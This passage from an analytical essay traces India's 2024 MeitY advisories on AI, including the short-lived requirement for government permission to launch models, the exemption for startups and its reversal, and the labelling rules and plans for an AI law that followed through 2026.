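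Sinha called the advisory "ill-conceived and poorly drafted" and compared it to a draft encryption policy that the government withdrew within a month in 2015, blaming a junior officer. The Internet Governance Project questioned the motive, arguing that restrictions on large platforms let the government "strategically exert control" over AI in India. It contrasted the treatment of Gemini with that of Krutrim, a recently launched Indian chatbot whose inaccurate and fabricated answers attracted less attention. One comparison cannot prove a motive, and Google's product had far more users to mislead, but Krutrim was a much clearer example of an unreliable model.

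The strongest civil-liberties objection concerns the combined effect of the clauses on permission and elections. Shortly before an election, the government could have decided which chatbots were reliable enough to answer questions about it, with no published criteria and no appeal. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation had already raised a question about ministers' power over online content. The advisory made that question more pressing, because a minister who objects to an answer has to do so in public, but officials could have left an application unanswered without anyone outside the company knowing.

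### Permission and the user-harm test

Much of the letter was compatible with what Chandrasekhar had said in 2023. The duty to keep unlawful content off a service concerned harm to users, and warning labels fit the "obligation of safe use" he had wanted to place on AI platforms. The permission requirement was different because it depended on the condition of the model before release, whether or not the model had harmed anyone. A developer would have needed approval for an unfinished program that only wrote poetry, but might not have needed it for a well-tested program it considered reliable, even if people later used that program for fraud.

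Chandrasekhar tried to tie the permission requirement back to user harm. In another post on 4 March, which Sinha quotes, he wrote about "undertested" AI that causes harm or enables unlawful content, and presented permission as a way for platforms to protect themselves from the resulting liability. On that reading, a company could choose not to apply and accept the risk, much as it could under a law that applied only after harm. But the ministry had written "must" and had not limited the clause to models that cause harm.

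## The startup exemption, the withdrawal and what followed

The ministry sent its advisory on a Friday, and founders and investors attacked it over the weekend. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote "What a travesty", according to Kowatek's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*, a copy of a TechCrunch article.

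Pratik Desai, the founder of Kissan AI, which makes AI tools for Indian farmers, called the advisory "terrible and demotivating". After four years of full-time work, his team was training a low-cost model to deal with crop pests and diseases. The model had nothing to do with elections or Modi, but it was unfinished, so the advisory's wording gave him good reason to think he needed permission.

Nachiappan reports in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that startups also warned that the requirement would favour large companies, which can afford to comply with heavy regulation. The argument was strong because an application costs about the same to prepare whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million. MeitY had also set no time limit for its decisions, and a startup might run out of money during a wait of several months that Google could withstand. An anonymous post in LocalCircles' *AI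 regulations in India* predicted forms in triplicate for anyone deploying even a "7b" model, which has seven billion parameters and is small by industry standards. The writer thought that every company with a generative model now needed approval. The letter covered only "under-testing / unreliable" models, but it didn't define those words, so nobody could rule out the broader reading.

### Chandrasekhar's posts of 4 March

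Chandrasekhar responded on X on 4 March. In the post, reproduced by The Wire (2024), he wrote that the advisory "needs to be understood". He said it was aimed at "significant" platforms, and that the permission requirement was "only for large platforms and will not apply to startups".

MeitY had addressed the letter to "all intermediaries / platforms", with no size test and no exemption for startups, so readers who thought it covered startups were right. Chandrasekhar's exemption was a new policy, though he presented it as an explanation of the existing one.

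Chandrasekhar may have had the advisory's recipients in mind when he said startups were exempt. Business Today (2024) reports that the ministry sent the December advisory and both March advisories to the same eight recipients: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI), and ShareChat. If officials meant only those eight, the exemption described their intention fairly well. But a founder who obtained a copy would have seen the word "all" and could not have known who else had received it.

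The exemption was also hard to apply. As AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) points out, neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules define "startup" or a "large" platform, and some startups have many users. ShareChat, a venture-funded Indian social network, could plausibly have claimed to be both. The Rules do define a "significant social media intermediary" by its number of users, and Vaishnaw said the same day that the advisory was for companies in that category. That test would have been clearer, but it fits AI companies badly because ChatGPT is not a social network. The ministry's own list includes Microsoft and LinkedIn in place of OpenAI.

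Desai called the exemption "a good start" and asked the government to define a startup by revenue and number of users, according to Deccan Herald (2024). Others asked who would approve the models and how officials would decide whether a model had passed its tests, but Chandrasekhar did not answer either question in his posts.

He also wrote that the advisory was aimed at "untested AI platforms". This narrowed the requirement a second time, because the letter had covered unreliable models as well as those still under test. Gemini, which had started the dispute, might then not have needed permission, since Google had presumably tested it before release and had admitted only that it might be unreliable.

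His third point was the "insurance policy" against consumer lawsuits. MeitY had not promised immunity and could not have given much. Consumers can bring claims under other statutes, such as the Consumer Protection Act, 2019, and a ministry cannot amend a statute by writing to companies. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* lists that Act among the laws that apply to AI. The argument also fit poorly with the exemption, as Sinha had implied by asking about smaller companies. Exempting startups makes sense only if seeking permission was a burden, as the founders had said.

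The exemption probably gave startups some protection in practice. A startup could have shown the minister's post on X to any official who complained, and the government would have looked foolish prosecuting a company he had publicly excused. But the post did not amend the letter, and a later minister could have ignored it.

Chandrasekhar had also told the press that the advisory was "signalling that this is the future of regulation", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the same TechCrunch article. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of voluntary insurance, because it implies that the ministry would later require what it was now requesting. Companies had reason to believe him. AZB & Partners cite media reports that the advisory's recommendations had come out of the ministry's work on the Digital India Act, which it was likely to release for consultation in July 2024. The ministry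 had indicated that it might amend the IT Rules first if the Act took longer.

### The advisory of 15 March

MeitY replaced the letter on 15 March, the day before companies' status reports were due, and dropped both the reports and the permission requirement. AZB & Partners presume that industry's concerns were the reason, and the timing makes that likely. The change did not affect the December advisory on deepfakes, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

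Most of the advisory's other provisions remained. Companies still had to label under-tested or unreliable models as fallible, and the ministry still suggested a "consent popup" but now also accepted an equivalent mechanism. JSA noted that such a popup only informs users, whereas asking for consent should let them refuse. The ministry had still not explained what "under-tested" or "unreliable" meant, but this mattered much less than before because a company that was unsure could add a warning.

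The ministry also kept the clause against "any bias or discrimination" and threats to the electoral process. S. Krishnan, the IT secretary and the ministry's most senior civil servant, had said the ministry issued the 1 March advisory mainly because AI tools gave different results depending on where people used them. Voting was five weeks away, so officials had little reason to drop the clause. AZB & Partners observed that without a definition of bias, each company would have to make its own subjective assessment.

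The new letter's wording was broader in one respect. AZB & Partners and JSA both say that companies now had to keep out content unlawful under any law in force, whereas the first letter had mentioned only the IT Act and the IT Rules. The change probably added little, because Rule 3(1)(b), as reprinted in Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, already covers information that "violates any law for the time being in force".

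Accounts differ on how far the ministry relaxed its demand for identifying marks on synthetic content. In the first letter it had wanted marks that could identify the "creator or first originator" of a deepfake. Lexplosion, a compliance company, includes the same words in its summary of the second letter, but MyIndMakers' *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* and the TechCrunch summary in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches* both report that the ministry had removed them. The press accounts are more convincing, since TechCrunch had reviewed a copy and MyIndMakers quotes the replacement sentence. Under that sentence, if a user altered content, the metadata had to make it possible to identify "such user or computer resource". The ministry had given up tracing the first author of a deepfake, but a company might still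 have had to record which of its users had edited a video, so the concession to privacy was smaller than the headlines suggested.

The revised advisory dropped the permission requirement for all companies, including the biggest. As Lexplosion restates the new clause, a company could offer an under-tested model "only after appropriately labelling" its possible unreliability, and the clause no longer mentions permission. AZB & Partners and JSA also read the changes this way. Some lawyers wrote, incorrectly, that the biggest companies still needed permission. Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024) describes the revised advisory as limiting the requirement to eight platforms, and Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, carried a second piece with the same claim. The advisory had eight recipients, and the lawyers had probably combined that list with Chandrasekhar's earlier statement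 that only large platforms needed permission. The mistake was easy to make because the ministry had not put the new letter online when TechCrunch reported on it.

Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, saw the reversal as evidence of a "nimble" government that could protect innovation and still intervene when problems arose, though he also said that the ministry's clarifications "muddied the waters further". The ministry abandoned the policy quickly, in two weeks. But the objections that founders raised over one weekend were obvious, and officials could have heard them before 1 March by showing a draft to a few startups.

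### One chatbot under three versions

To see the differences, suppose that three companies each want to offer Indians a chatbot that is still being tested and sometimes gives made-up answers. The first is Google, the second is a small Indian startup with its own model, and the third hosts an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download and run.

| Company | Letter of 1 March | Posts of 4 March | Letter of 15 March |
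|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Needs permission, must warn users about errors and must report to MeitY | Still needs permission | No permission or report; must warn users about errors |
| Indian startup | Same as Google | No permission; unclear whether the other duties apply | Same as Google |
| Host of an open-weight model | Same as Google | Depends on whether the host is "large" or a startup | Same as Google |

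The exemption for startups lasted eleven days. Chandrasekhar had said that the whole advisory was aimed at significant platforms, so after 4 March startups could reasonably have believed that the labelling and bias clauses didn't apply to them either. But the ministry's rewritten advisory again addressed all intermediaries and platforms, and AZB & Partners note that it included none of the ministers' clarifications. Going by its wording, startups had lost their exemption from the duties that remained. Officials continued to say in public that they meant only the large social networks, and Top Indian News reported that the new advisory did not cover Krutrim or Sarvam AI, two Indian AI companies. Startups that ignored the advisory were therefore unlikely to get into trouble, although its text did not exempt them.

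Open-weight models are the hardest case. The ministry had tied permission to a model's use and its "availability" to Indian users, so if ten companies hosted the same model, each might have had to apply separately. Chandrasekhar's posts did not settle this, because he sorted companies by size, and a host could be a student project or one of the world's largest cloud providers. After 15 March, any host could easily put a warning on its website, but permanently marking the output was harder. AZB & Partners argue that labelling is mostly possible during training, which other companies do not control. This is somewhat overstated, since a host can add metadata to a picture after the model generates it. But someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the mark out.

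### Labelling becomes a rule

Chandrasekhar left office before he could develop either idea. He lost his race for a parliamentary seat in Kerala in the 2024 general election, and Modi formed a new government without him that June. Jitin Prasada took over as minister of state at MeitY. In March 2025 Chandrasekhar became president of the BJP in Kerala.

On 10 February 2026 the government amended the IT Rules to require labels on some synthetic content, with effect from 20 February. CMS calls the new requirements India's first binding duties specific to AI. They cover audio, images and video that have been created or altered so that they appear real and people are likely to mistake them for a real person or event. Routine editing, document preparation and accessibility tools are exempt. An intermediary whose service can produce such material must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata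 with a unique identifier, which it may not let anyone remove. It must also use technical measures to prevent unlawful material, including intimate images made without consent and deceptive depictions of real people.

The government distinguished large services from small ones more clearly than Chandrasekhar had. Significant social media intermediaries must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content before publishing it. Smaller services do not have to take those steps but must still label what their own tools produce, so there is no general exemption for startups. A service that fails to comply can lose its safe harbour. Platforms must also remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or a competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer.

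CMS describes the amendments as codifying the substance of the advisories on labelling, identifiers and automated tools. That is fair for deepfakes, which had worried the government since November 2023. But the 2024 advisories also covered text, and the definition in the amended Rules does not, so Gemini's written answer about Modi would not have needed a label under the Rules. The amendments also did not make binding the clause on bias or the general warning that a model may be unreliable. These were the clauses closest to the Gemini dispute, and CMS still attributes both to the ministry's advisories.

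### From no AI law to plans for one

The government held to its position against a separate AI law for longer. MeitY published its India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. On 19 December, Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that a "new horizontal AI law", meaning one law for all sectors, was not required "at this stage". According to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he also said that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems".

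This was close to Chandrasekhar's position in Mumbai in 2023, when he combined "no separate legislation" with special treatment for high-risk AI and a role for sectoral regulators. It had a similar weakness. Prasada acknowledged that the guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies and relied on existing laws. They probably would not have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous system that broke none of those laws.

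The position changed over the following summer. Vaishnaw said in an interview on 10 June 2026 that India needed a new law on AI. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Krishnan said on 3 July that existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but "We may need to make a new law". He said his officials could prepare draft legislation, but he could not say when it would come out. On 9 July a senior MeitY official, whom CMS does not name, said that drafting would begin soon.

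Later that month, Krishnan gave part of his reasoning, saying that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation and "today they're regulating access to certain frontier models", the most advanced ones. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that he wanted safeguards that AI platforms must follow but that would not stifle innovation. Apart from the reference to the United States, his remarks were close to Chandrasekhar's position in 2023.

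Vaishnaw announced on 8 October that the government would publish a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month. Its themes would include AI safety, deepfakes and "user harm", according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). "User harm" was a favourite phrase of Chandrasekhar, who had left the ministry more than two years earlier. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" and now required legislation, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported. He had told Parliament in April 2023 that the government was not considering a law. He did not say what had changed his mind, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly,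 but proposed no specific duties for them. He did say that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses.

The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The government had not yet said whether it would again ask companies to get permission before releasing a model. This time it was planning a statute, which could make such a requirement binding.
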